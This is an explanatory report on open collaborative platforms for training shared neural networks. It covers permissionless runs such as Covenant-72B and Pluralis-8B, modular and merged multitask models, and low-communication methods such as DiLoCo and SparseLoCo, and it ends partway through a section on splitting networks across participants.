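# Open Platforms for Training Shared Neural Networks and the Pace of AI Progress

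## What is an open platform for training a shared network?

An open collaborative training platform is a system through which many independent participants help train one shared neural network. The participants may be people, organisations or AI agents, and they may contribute computing power, data, tasks or methods. By contrast, most leading AI models are each trained by a single company in data centres it controls, and outsiders get access only when the model is finished. Several projects already partly open training to outsiders, but they differ considerably in what they allow outsiders to do. These differences are hard to see without a rough idea of what training involves.

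### Weights, gradients and training runs

A neural network consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers, with connections that carry numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. The weights are learned from examples during training, not written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, makes this its main distinction between neural networks and ordinary software.

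For a language model the examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass the network takes some text and predicts the token that comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the token that really follows and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. In the backward pass it works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these answers, one per weight, is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

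new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a network has one weight, currently 2, and multiplies its input by that weight. If the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the network outputs 6 and misses by 3. If the loss is the square of the miss, the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The gradient is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step raises the weight to 2.18 and the output to 6.54. Further steps bring the weight close to 3.

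In practice, each training step averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and a training run is the whole sequence of steps. Developers usually begin with pre-training on an enormous body of general text. During post-training, the network then learns from chosen examples, or attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well.

Averaging gradients lets people share the work of training a network. Two people with identical copies of the network can each process half of a batch, swap gradients and average them. Apart from rounding, they get the same result as one machine processing the whole batch. The result is correct even if they don't know or trust each other, provided both did the work honestly. But each gradient has one number for every weight in the network, which is a lot to send over a home internet connection.

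Researchers measure the size of a run by its compute, the amount of calculation in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The standard estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for computer code, explains the factor of 6. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in 2 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or 4, because it computes gradients for each layer's inputs as well as for the weights.

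*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a network of 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out the compute used to relate the tokens of a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Including it, as the fuller count in *CWM* does, would add only about 2 per cent here, because the passages were at most 2,048 tokens long. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the same approximation to companies that need to know which duties under the EU's AI Act apply to them.

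The estimate covers only the arithmetic that training requires, and computers may do more. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a run in which the participants' computers repeated every forward pass to save memory. Training therefore took roughly 8 operations per weight and token, a third more than the formula gives.

### Five things a platform can open

The word "open" can apply to a project's computing power, data, tasks, methods or decisions, and a project that opens one of these may keep the others closed.

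Computing power is the easiest part to open. Avraham and colleagues describe a run that trained a language model called Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed to it, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The run was permissionless, meaning that nobody needed an organiser's approval to join. However, Pluralis Research, the company behind it, had already chosen the network's design and training text. A program called the Authorizer checked each newcomer's software and assigned the machine a part of the network to train. Covenant-72B was also permissionless, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rules out nearly everyone in practice.

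Opening the data means letting outsiders supply what the network learns from. This is central to Project Tapestry, a consortium effort by a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* lists several grades of contribution considered at the planning meeting: data that anyone may have, data that the consortium may train on but not pass on, data that never leave the owner's computers, and data that the owner uses only for a private version of the model. Covenant-72B was deliberately closed in this respect. The organisers assigned text to each participant, and their software gave a negative score to anyone whose update improved the network more on random text than on the assigned text.

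A task is something the network should learn to do, together with a way to tell whether it has done it. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page invites contributions including evaluation environments (programs in which a network attempts a task and gets a score) and records of which answers people prefer. Participants in the Pluralis-8B run and in the pre-training of Covenant-72B could not choose the task. Their machines all worked on predicting the next token of text that the organisers had picked.

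It matters whether outsiders can change a platform's training methods or only read them. Pluralis published its code, so anyone can study it or start a separate run. Within Pluralis's own run, however, the Authorizer verified that each participant was using the official software, so a participant with a better training method could not simply apply it. Project Tapestry takes proposals for code changes in public, and one problem it has given contributors is how often distant sites should merge their weights.

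Decisions come last because projects are least willing to share them. Someone has to choose the design, judge contributions and decide when the network is ready. In the Covenant-72B run, strangers could supply computing power, but the organisers controlled the training. When fewer participants turned up partway through than the schedule assumed, the organisers held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to extend the training. Tapestry promises its contributors a say in governance. The technical pages of the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* assign one work group to draft safeguards against capture, where one party gains effective control over a project meant to be shared, though the work groups are still provisional.

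### Anyone, any task

In its strong form, an open platform lets anyone train one shared network on any task without needing approval. Participants, not an organiser, choose what the network should learn and supply the examples or the scoring. What the network learns goes into the version that everyone uses. For example, a translator could teach it a language it handles badly, an engineer could teach it to read bridge inspections, and each would benefit from the other's work.

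If the translator's improvement stays in a private copy, the result is ordinary fine-tuning, which people already do with downloaded models. If the organiser picks the tasks, the participants are lending hardware, as they did to Pluralis. The shared network could be a connected set of modules, so long as all participants can improve and use it.

A platform open to anyone can still reject contributions. Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that applied a participant's update, measured whether the loss fell on small batches of text, and chose whose updates would count in each round. This worked because all participants were training for the same objective on text the organisers knew. An update that teaches the network to read bridge inspections may not lower its loss on general web pages, and may even raise it. This kind of validator would then reject the update, even though the strong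 form is meant to collect such contributions. A platform for any task therefore needs another way to judge updates. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B did not need one, and Tapestry relies on people to review updates before they enter the shared model.

### Arrangements that look similar

Open platforms are most often confused with open-weight models. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download the trained network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples, and notes that such releases usually lack the training data and training code, so "open source" is the wrong name for them. People can modify the copies they download, but their changes are not added to a shared network. Yann LeCun, the AI Alliance's chief science advisor, makes this complaint on the Alliance's page: "Most of the world downloads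 the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

A platform could also let people help train a network without ever giving them access to the whole network. Covenant AI released its network's weights under a permissive licence, but Agora's design splits the network so that each participant holds only one part. Avraham and colleagues hope that future versions will make it impossible to extract the rest.

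In federated learning, training data stay on their owner's computers. The network's weights go to those computers for training, and only the updated weights or the changes to them go back. According to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit*, a working paper for the summit called this principle "Visit, Don't Move". Under that proposal, AI companies would train their own models inside secure, locally controlled systems. The data owners would keep their data, and the company would still own the network. Apart from leaving the data with their owners, a federated project can thus be entirely closed. Covenant-72B was open to strangers but not federated, since participants downloaded their text from a common store. Tapestry combines federated learning with open participation.

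The terms for training on computers that are far apart are used inconsistently. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses "decentralized" both for a giant company that links its own data centres and for thousands of strangers who pool spare machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate terms because the two have different motives and pose different problems for governments. It defines distributed training as training that a central entity coordinates across physically distant pools of compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Companies do this largely because of electricity, since the biggest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, which is hard to find at a single site. Decentralised training relies on computers and contributions from a community, with no central coordinating entity.

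The distinction is useful, but actual projects do not fit the definitions neatly. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. They still use INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run by the start-up Prime Intellect, as their example of decentralised training, although Lidin and colleagues class it as a run for approved participants only. Pluralis-8B was open to anyone, yet Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized". It relied on Pluralis's own machines to do all the weight averaging, because a contributor might drop out halfway.

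Project Tapestry is even harder to classify. The AI Alliance describes its operating model as decentralised contribution with "centralized technical integration", and on the same page promises training with "no single authority over the run". Member institutions train the shared model on their own computers and return updates, which a core reviews and combines. If the core counts as a central coordinating entity, Kryś and colleagues' wording would make Tapestry distributed training, like GPT-4.5. That seems wrong because OpenAI can redirect its data centres as it likes, whereas Tapestry's members own their machines and can leave with their data. Calling Tapestry simply "decentralised" also seems wrong, because whoever runs the core can refuse an update or, under the proposals from the Paris workshop, roll back one that has already been added.

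The definitions combine ownership of the computers with control of the merging, but Tapestry spreads ownership while concentrating control. It is more practical to call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates distant sites, and "decentralised" when the computers belong to many parties and there is little or no central control. In mixed cases, it helps to say which powers the centre has kept. How to describe Tapestry depends on who will govern the core, which its members have not finished deciding.

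### What follows from the strong form

Whether a platform for anyone and any task would work depends partly on engineering. The network would have to learn from many people without losing what others had taught it, over ordinary internet connections, and with enough compute to be worth using. Even if it did, it might not speed up AI progress, since the largest companies can adopt any method that an open project publishes, and contributors may add little that those companies lack. It is also unclear whether speeding up progress this way would be good, because a platform open to a translator who improves the network is also open to saboteurs, and people disagree about whether faster progress would make the world better off.

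## How can many people teach one network different tasks?

Training a neural network on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, because the training changes weights that the old tasks depend on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general language model's average score on nine multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 68.7 to 40.5 after further training on computer code. If an engineer caused similar forgetting while teaching a shared network to read bridge inspections, a translator who relied on that network would get worse translations.

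An organiser can keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks by training it on every task at once, but must then hold all the data and repeat the training whenever someone brings a new task. An open platform needs a way for people who may never meet to add tasks one at a time.

### Early ideas

In *One Big Net For Everything*, Schmidhuber (2018) proposed a single network that keeps learning new skills. A copy of the network first learns the new skill, by trial and error if nobody can demonstrate it, and may forget old skills. The main network then trains on recordings of the copy performing the new skill, mixed with recordings of the older skills worth keeping. Schmidhuber expected related skills to share parts of the network, which would make later skills faster to learn. But someone has to store the recordings and retrain the network on old skills each time a new one is added. One laboratory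 could manage that, but the storage and retraining would keep growing on a platform with thousands of participants.

OpenAI's Universe, released in December 2016, focused on supplying the tasks. It let an AI agent operate games, websites and other programs by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that a single agent could practise on all of them and apply what it learned to unfamiliar ones. OpenAI later retired Universe, but the idea of a shared collection of practice tasks has returned with language models.

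### Paths through a shared network

*An Evolutionary Approach to Dynamic Introduction of Tasks in Large-scale Multitask Learning*, by Gesmundo and Dean of Google (2022), describes the most developed design for a network that grows task by task. The system starts from one trained network, called the root. In the main experiment, the root was a Vision Transformer, a network for images, with 24 main layers and 307 million weights. Each task has a path, the sequence of layers that processes its images. Paths can share layers, and each path ends in a head, a final layer with one output for each possible answer. An earlier version, *muNet* (2022), also built a system this way, one task at a time.

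One of the added tasks was reading handwritten digits in Telugu, a script of southern India, from a dataset of only about 2,500 images. The system has no Telugu path yet, so the program begins by choosing a parent at random from the paths for other tasks, perhaps the one for Bangla digits.

Next it makes a child by mutating the parent. It copies each layer with a probability that starts at 20 per cent, and the child can train the copies. For the remaining layers, the child uses the parent's own, which stay frozen, meaning that their weights cannot change. The root has 27 components below the head (the 24 main layers and three that prepare the image), so a child copies about five on average. Training settings such as the learning rate can mutate too, but only to a neighbouring value on a fixed list. Because Telugu is a new task, the child also gets a new head with random weights.

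The program then trains the child on the Telugu images. Gradients pass through the frozen layers, but the program adjusts only the copied layers and the head. It periodically tests the child on images kept out of training and scores it by the proportion of correct answers. It discards children that score no higher than their parents.

Later children mostly come from the best Telugu paths found so far. The program goes through these from the highest score down and accepts each as a parent with a probability that starts at 1 and halves each time the path is used. The search therefore gradually moves away from a good path whose children bring no improvement. At the end of the round, only the best Telugu path stays in the system, and the next task may build on its layers. In the experiment, the best path had inherited layers from the Bangla and Devanagari digit tasks. It classified 97.8 per cent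 of the test images correctly after one round and 99.4 per cent after two.

The old tasks are safe because no step in this procedure can change a layer that another path uses. The Bangla path gives exactly the same answers after the Telugu path is added. The design also rules out gradient interference, where two tasks pull the same weight in opposite directions, because each trainable layer receives gradients from only one task. Protection is weaker against negative transfer, where knowledge from one task makes performance on another worse. The program tries many parents and keeps what works, but a short search may miss the best one.

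Owners can also keep a task private. Its path may use public layers, but the system stops other tasks from using the layers trained on the private data. If the owner withdraws, deleting those layers removes everything the system learned from that data.

This protection has drawbacks. The Bangla path does not benefit from the work on Telugu until someone runs a new search for Bangla. The system also needs a task label for each image, because the task determines the path. And the network grows quickly: with 69 image-classification tasks it had 13.1 billion weights, though any one task used only 2.3 per cent of them. Sixty-nine separate copies of the root would have had about 21.2 billion, so sharing reduced the total by 38 per cent.

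Sharing went together with better accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, the system scored 86.4 per cent, compared with 85.3 for fine-tuning the same root on ImageNet alone with a similar number of training steps. The layers in the ImageNet path had received 39 per cent of their training on two other datasets. However, the system scored only 33 per cent on judging which way toy objects faced, while the best published method scored 100. Fine-tuning the root directly did even worse, at 27.5. All the paths start from the same root, so they can evidently inherit its weaknesses.

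Gesmundo (2022), in *A Continual Development Methodology for Large-scale Multitask Dynamic ML Systems*, extended the system to 124 tasks and changed the score to reward reuse:

score = accuracy × s^(weights/P) × s^(operations/F)

The constant s is at most 1, and P and F set how many weights and operations count as large. If k tasks share a weight, it adds 1/k to each task's weight count. With s = 0.99, a path with a weight count of P loses 1 per cent of its score. If two paths are equally accurate, the one built from layers that other tasks already use therefore scores higher.

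Gesmundo compared this version with fine-tuning a separate network for each task. On eight character-recognition tasks, average accuracy rose from 81.5 to 96.7 per cent. On ten tasks chosen to be as different as possible, it rose only from 81.4 to 85.2 per cent. The search also tuned the training settings, so the gains did not come from sharing alone, but it is plausible that similar tasks benefit more from sharing. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models. Its method for joint fine-tuning gained most over its rivals when the participants' tasks were closely related. A platform open to any task would bring together many unrelated tasks, so some participants may gain little from others' work.

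### One agent for each task

Until then, a single program had worked on the tasks one at a time. In *A Multiagent Framework for the Asynchronous and Collaborative Extension of Multitask ML*, Gesmundo (2022) gave each task its own agent, a program that searches for a better path for that task, and the agents ran in parallel. Gesmundo wanted a system that thousands of engineers could extend together, and that perhaps tens of millions of people could add tasks and data to without knowing any machine learning.

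The agents never need to exchange gradients. Each one reads the current state of the system from shared storage when it starts a search, and later agents can build on what it saves there. The agents do not need matching hardware either. In a small trial, Gesmundo ran one agent on a specialised AI chip, one on a graphics card and one on an ordinary processor, each in a different data centre.

The main experiments measured how much time the agents saved compared with one program working through the same tasks:

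| Tasks | Agents | Speed-up | Share of the possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognition | 8 | 6.64 times | 83% |
| Ten dissimilar image tasks | 10 | 7.66 times | 77% |
| The full system | 124 | about 26 times | 21% |

These figures measure elapsed time. The agents did as much training as the single program, but simultaneously on more machines. The speedup fell short of the maximum because every agent had to wait for the slowest one before starting the next round, and tasks with large datasets took much longer. In the full system, some agents trained each path on a few hundred images and others on hundreds of thousands. Even so, a four-week experiment would take about a day.

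In the first round, the parallel agents produced clearly less accurate paths than the single program. Agents that all start together have only the root to build on, whereas when tasks run in sequence, the eighth can reuse layers from any of the previous seven. The gap was larger for character recognition, where the tasks could benefit more from one another, and it shrank to within statistical noise after a few rounds. Newcomers to an open platform would face the same limitation, because they can reuse only what others have finished and shared.

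Gesmundo then ran all 124 agents for 16 more rounds on the existing system, and average test accuracy rose from 90.50 to 90.65 per cent. The gain may have been small because the system had already had a lot of training on these tasks. The result is good evidence that many agents can work on one network without damaging it, but weak evidence that their collaboration makes the network much better.

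A follow-up paper, *Multipath agents for modular multitask ML systems* (Gesmundo, 2023), gives a clearer case of one task helping another. It introduces a second kind of agent, which runs several frozen paths in parallel and learns how much weight to give each for a particular image. Using paths for wildlife photographs and for unusually difficult images, the agent raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.66 to 87.39 per cent while training only three small layers.

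Gesmundo ran every agent inside Google, with no outside contributors, and all of them worked on image classification. The framework would allow agents with different methods, goals and kinds of data, but the experiments did not try such a mixture, and in the multiagent experiments every agent used the same method. Image classification is unusually easy to score because each test image has a known label. A contribution that taught the network to translate would be harder to judge, and an outsider might have reasons to submit a bad one.

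### Building a model the way people build software

Raffel (2021), in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, argued that AI researchers should copy the ways programmers handle contributions from strangers. Most trained models never change after release. People use them until a better one comes along, usually also made by a small, wealthy team. By contrast, volunteers have added features and thousands of corrections to the programming language Python over decades.

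Contributors to open-source software submit patches, small changes that maintainers can inspect and accept. Ordinary training alters every weight in a network, so the equivalent of a patch would be as big as the model. Raffel pointed to ways of making it smaller. He and his colleagues had found that training as few as 0.5 per cent of a network's weights could work about as well as training all of them. Another option is to leave the existing weights unchanged and add a small trainable module.

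Maintainers then have to merge patches that several people made independently. Software tools can detect when two programmers have edited the same line, but there is no such warning for conflicting changes to a weight, because two numbers can always be averaged. If one participant's training raises a weight by 0.2 and another's lowers it by 0.2, averaging cancels both changes, and nobody will notice until the merged model fails at something. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) treats this kind of interference as the central problem in combining fine-tuned models.

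Software maintainers use tests to catch such failures. Raffel suggested measuring a model's performance on a set of tasks before accepting a change. This could work on a platform for any task if participants added a test with each new task, as programmers do with new features. But it takes a lot of compute if every test requires fine-tuning on dozens of tasks, and it protects only the abilities that somebody thought to test. There is also no agreed standard for passing. In a later version of the proposal, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Raffel quotes the software researcher Christian Kästner, who asks whether a model is "acceptable" rather than "correct".

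Users could tell from the version number how much a model might have changed. A patch release would change some weights without noticeably harming performance on any supported task. A minor release could alter the network's structure while keeping most of its weights, and a major release could replace everything. Raffel illustrated the scheme with an imaginary language model called CLAMP. A university with little computing power releases version 1.0.0, two other institutions separately train it further, and the maintainers merge both improvements into version 1.0.1.

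Some of the tools for this now exist. Kandpal and colleagues built Git-Theta, which extends the version-control program git to neural networks. An example in the *git theta slides* merges models trained on two different language tasks by averaging them, and records the merge in the project's history like a code change. But git cannot provide a merging method that reliably keeps what both contributors taught the model.

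### Averaging whole models

Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, tested whether repeated averaging could do this. Each contributor downloads the current shared model, fine-tunes it on a dataset of their own and uploads the resulting weights. A central repository averages them:

new shared model = (model₁ + model₂ + … + modelₙ) / n

Contributors then download the new model and begin again. They never share their data, and the repository does no training. Many people already fine-tune models for their own purposes, so the scheme would use that work to improve a model everyone can use.

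The researchers started from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and used 35 English datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment and classifying topics. In each of 30 rounds, they simulated eight contributors by drawing eight datasets at random. To test a shared model, they fine-tuned it on each dataset separately. The ColD Fusion model beat the original RoBERTa by up to 2.33 percentage points on average, compared with gains of 0.92 points from a single round of averaging and 1.62 from conventional training on all the tasks together. The ColD Fusion model was a better starting point than RoBERTa for three-quarters of the datasets, and on the worst one it scored 1.73 points lower.

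The shared model improved results as much on 12 datasets that had played no part in the averaging as on the 24 that had. With only 100 examples of a new task, its advantage over RoBERTa reached 6.73 points. So the shared model had learned something more general than the contributors' tasks.

But these scores were measured after each user had fine-tuned the model again. When only a new final layer was trained instead, the shared model did much better on tasks it had seen than on new ones. It was a good common starting point, but participants could not yet teach it a task and then use it without fine-tuning it again. The experiments also had no real contributors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call their work "a method for multitasking, not a platform", and note that a platform would need somewhere to host the models and a way to detect faulty or malicious ones.

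### Combining separate experts

FlexOlmo keeps the contributors' weights separate. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called the router selects which experts process each token.

Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then receives this model and trains one new expert on their own data. The new expert trains alongside the public expert, which stays frozen along with the rest of the network. Because all the experts learn to work with the same public model, they become compatible with one another even though their owners never meet. In a test with four experts, the full method averaged 47.8 across the benchmarks, while a version without this step averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

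The router also has to work without joint training. Each owner supplies a list of numbers that summarises their kind of text, and the router compares each token with these lists. An owner's expert is used only if its match beats the public expert's by a set margin. Without the margin, the router might send text to experts that handle it badly, because no owner could train against the other owners' experts. Unlike Gesmundo and Dean's system, FlexOlmo needs no task label, since the text determines which experts are active.

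The final model combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method. Shi and colleagues reported a gain of 41 per cent over the public model, although these averages imply about 24 per cent. The combined model did not show the damage caused by training on code alone, and its score of 70.8 on the nine multiple-choice benchmarks was slightly above the public model's.

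In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on everyone's data together scored 46.3 with the same compute, which was enough to cover only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the compute and all the data. Separate training is thus a reasonable use of limited compute, but an organiser who can collect all the data and pay for more training will get a better model.

That comparison is irrelevant to an owner who cannot hand over data. FlexOlmo lets a hospital or a publisher contribute an expert without sharing its records, and withdraw the expert later. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. The privacy is incomplete. Given the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, the combined model reproduced 0.7 per cent of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that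 had not been trained on them. The experiment also did not involve independent data owners, since the researchers assembled all seven datasets themselves.

### Letting outsiders write the tasks

Since 2025, open contribution has increasingly meant creating tasks for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The start-up Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public collection of such tasks. According to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, the company sees training environments as a critical bottleneck and wants to counter the closed systems of the major AI laboratories.

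Besides tasks and scoring, an environment can supply tools for the model to use. AI Engineer, which organises conferences for software developers, describes an environment called WikiSearch, in which a model must answer questions using tools for searching Wikipedia. Its entry on the Hub is an ordinary software project, with version numbers and a list of the packages it needs. Raffel's idea has thus been adopted sooner for tasks than for models. A task written as code works with existing software tools, and other programmers can read it before using it.

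People can also easily divide up the work of building environments. A commenter whose post Kellogg (2025) shared in *Bluesky Thread* likens the Hub to Gym, an early OpenAI collection of simple control problems and Atari games, and argues that once the common framework exists, a community can build environments for many fields in parallel. The commenter doubts that reinforcement learning is the best way to learn from them in the long run. If that is right, the environments could still be useful with another training method.

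Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 contributed environments and tests after two months. The company had attracted them partly by paying bounties. Its *Own Your Intelligence* later reported more than 2,500 community environments. Neither figure shows how many are good enough to improve a model, or how many have been used for training. A parallel project, OpenEnv, has a technical committee that includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Prime Intellect.

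The Hub makes tasks openly available, but it doesn't use them to train a shared network. An engineer can publish an environment for reading bridge inspections, and anyone can train a model on it. Nothing guarantees that the trained weights will be contributed to a common model, or that the engineer will be able to use the result.

### Have general models made separate modules unnecessary?

Gesmundo and Dean's system needed a new head and a new path for each set of labels, whereas a general language model needs only a description of the task in words. Gesmundo acknowledged in 2022 that such models could already take on new tasks without further training, and they have improved greatly since. On this view, a platform of separate modules solves a problem that has mostly gone away. The translator and the engineer can both instruct the same model, and if it does badly, its developer can add suitable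 environments and train all the weights together. FlexOlmo's comparison also supports this view, because joint training performed better once it had enough compute and all the data.

The argument against relying on prompts is that a prompt does not change the model's weights, so what an engineer explains to the model today is unavailable to the next user. Making the lesson permanent requires training the model, which brings back the problems of forgetting, retraining costs and data ownership. Gesmundo objected that developers trained each large language model of 2022 from scratch at great expense, when they might have extended and reused the previous one.

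There is some evidence that modules still help a model that is already general. Shi and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo 2, an open language model, and added separate experts for mathematics and code. The modular version averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the standard OLMo 2 when its training continued from the same point with equal training compute. The modular version needs 2.5 times as much compute to run. Both models are small, so the advantage might not carry over to the largest systems.

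General models have removed most of the reason to build a separate module for each task. There is a stronger case for a separate module for each contributor, because a general model cannot learn from records that their owner is not allowed to release, and an owner who contributes a separate module can later withdraw it.

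## How can computers across the internet train one network?

On an open platform, much of the compute sits in homes, universities and small data centres that only the internet connects. Participants could train together by averaging their gradients after every batch, but home connections are slow. Epoch AI worked out how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed:

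- Data per update: 2 × 671 billion numbers × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits
- Time per update: 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days
- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion training tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000
- Total: 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 accounts for each computer sending its own gradient and receiving the average. If each update can take at most ten minutes, participants could train a network of up to about 600 million parameters this way. Chips inside a data-centre machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, more than ten thousand times as much as the home connection, so companies can synchronise at every step.

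### Training alone and synchronising occasionally

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the number of exchanges. In their method, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", each participant trains a full copy of the network alone for many steps before anyone sends anything. Call the shared weights θ, the number of participants M and the number of solo steps H. One round goes as follows:

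1. Every participant i copies the shared weights, so θᵢ = θ.
2. Each participant takes H ordinary training steps on their own data, which changes θᵢ. These are the inner steps. The update rule is AdamW, a common refinement of the simple rule that adjusts the step size for each weight.
3. Each participant subtracts the weights they ended with from the weights they started with: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The participants average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
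5. The outer optimiser uses Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights.

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the average of everyone's weights, as in ColD Fusion. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past differences:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

Here η is the outer learning rate. Suppose a weight starts the round at 2, and two participants move it to 2.3 and 2.1. The differences are −0.3 and −0.1, so Δ is −0.2, and plain averaging would give 2.2. If v was −0.1 after the earlier rounds, it becomes −0.29. With η = 0.6, the new weight is about 2.28. The weight moves further than the average because earlier rounds also raised it.

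The case for this is mostly empirical, since Δ is not in general the gradient of any function. Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 150 million parameters, using eight workers and 500 inner steps per round. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means the model predicts text better. Ordinary training with the same compute and an exchange at every step reached 15.30, and a single worker with an eighth of the compute reached 16.23.

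The method also tolerated long gaps between exchanges. Perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher with 1,000 inner steps than with 50. The final results also differed little between workers training on similar text and workers each training on a different cluster of related text, which is encouraging for a platform whose participants bring their own data.

With 500 inner steps, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example fall to about ten. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a network of the same design and size across data centres. Even with 300 inner steps, each site would need a 1.7-gigabit-per-second connection just to spend half its time calculating. That is 28 times the speed of the home connection, so participants also have to send less in each exchange.

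### Sending smaller updates

Quantisation rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits. The INTELLECT-1 run sent 8 bits per number instead of 32. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers and sends only those furthest from zero.

Sparsification alone could omit a weight's changes indefinitely if they were always small, even if they all pointed the same way. Error feedback prevents this by having each participant store whatever they did not send and add it to their next update.

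SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines all of these with DiLoCo's inner steps. If eᵢ is the store that participant i has carried over from earlier rounds, the calculation after the inner steps is:

aᵢ = βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(aᵢ))

eᵢ ← aᵢ − sᵢ

θ ← θ − α × (average of all the sᵢ)

Top-k keeps the k largest entries, Q rounds them, and sᵢ is what the participant sends. The constant β, which Lidin and colleagues set to 0.95, makes old leftovers fade, and α is the outer learning rate. Suppose a weight's difference is 0.01 in every round, and an entry must exceed 0.03 to be among the k largest. The weight's total grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, 0.0285 and then 0.0371, so the participant sends it in the fourth round.

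SparseLoCo has no separate outer momentum. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method, explains that the store has nearly the same effect when k is small, because most entries stay in it and accumulate from round to round.

The program divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and keeps 64 entries from each. Each entry takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. A block therefore shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which is 146 times smaller.

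Lidin and colleagues report about 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of calculation, with 30 inner steps per round. They give an upload limit of 110 megabits per second, but a compressed update for 72 billion weights would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, so the connections were probably faster.

In Epoch AI's example, the same settings would reduce total upload time from roughly 2,600 years to seven months. Downloading is a bigger problem, because each participant fetches everyone's compressed update and averages them locally. With 20 contributors, each one receives about 20 times as much data as it sends.

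### Communicating while training continues

DiLoCo leaves the connection idle during the inner steps, and then all participants need it at once while their processors wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads out the traffic by dividing the weights into fragments that participants synchronise at different times. With 24 fragments and 24 inner steps, for instance, they can exchange one fragment after every step. They still synchronise each fragment only once every 24 steps, but they never have to send all the weights at once.

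Participants also keep training while a fragment is being sent, and merge the average when it arrives a few steps later. The average is slightly out of date by then, but this does little harm if the delay is short. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) uses a similar delay so that the averaged update can be sent while training continues. According to Epoch AI, Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary synchronisation.

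Only so much communication can be hidden this way. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a delay of five steps without dividing the weights into fragments. The loss spiked as updates merged, and training broke down after about 900 steps. With the original Streaming DiLoCo settings, it broke down after about 500. The delay also saved almost no time on slow connections. *Streaming DiLoCo* recommends a delay of at most five steps, and if an exchange takes much longer than that, the processors still have to wait for the rest of it.

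### Splitting the network across participants

All of these methods require each participant to hold a full copy of the network. At 16 bits per weight, a network of 671 billion parameters takes up 1.3 terabytes, and training it takes several times more. A good consumer graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory.

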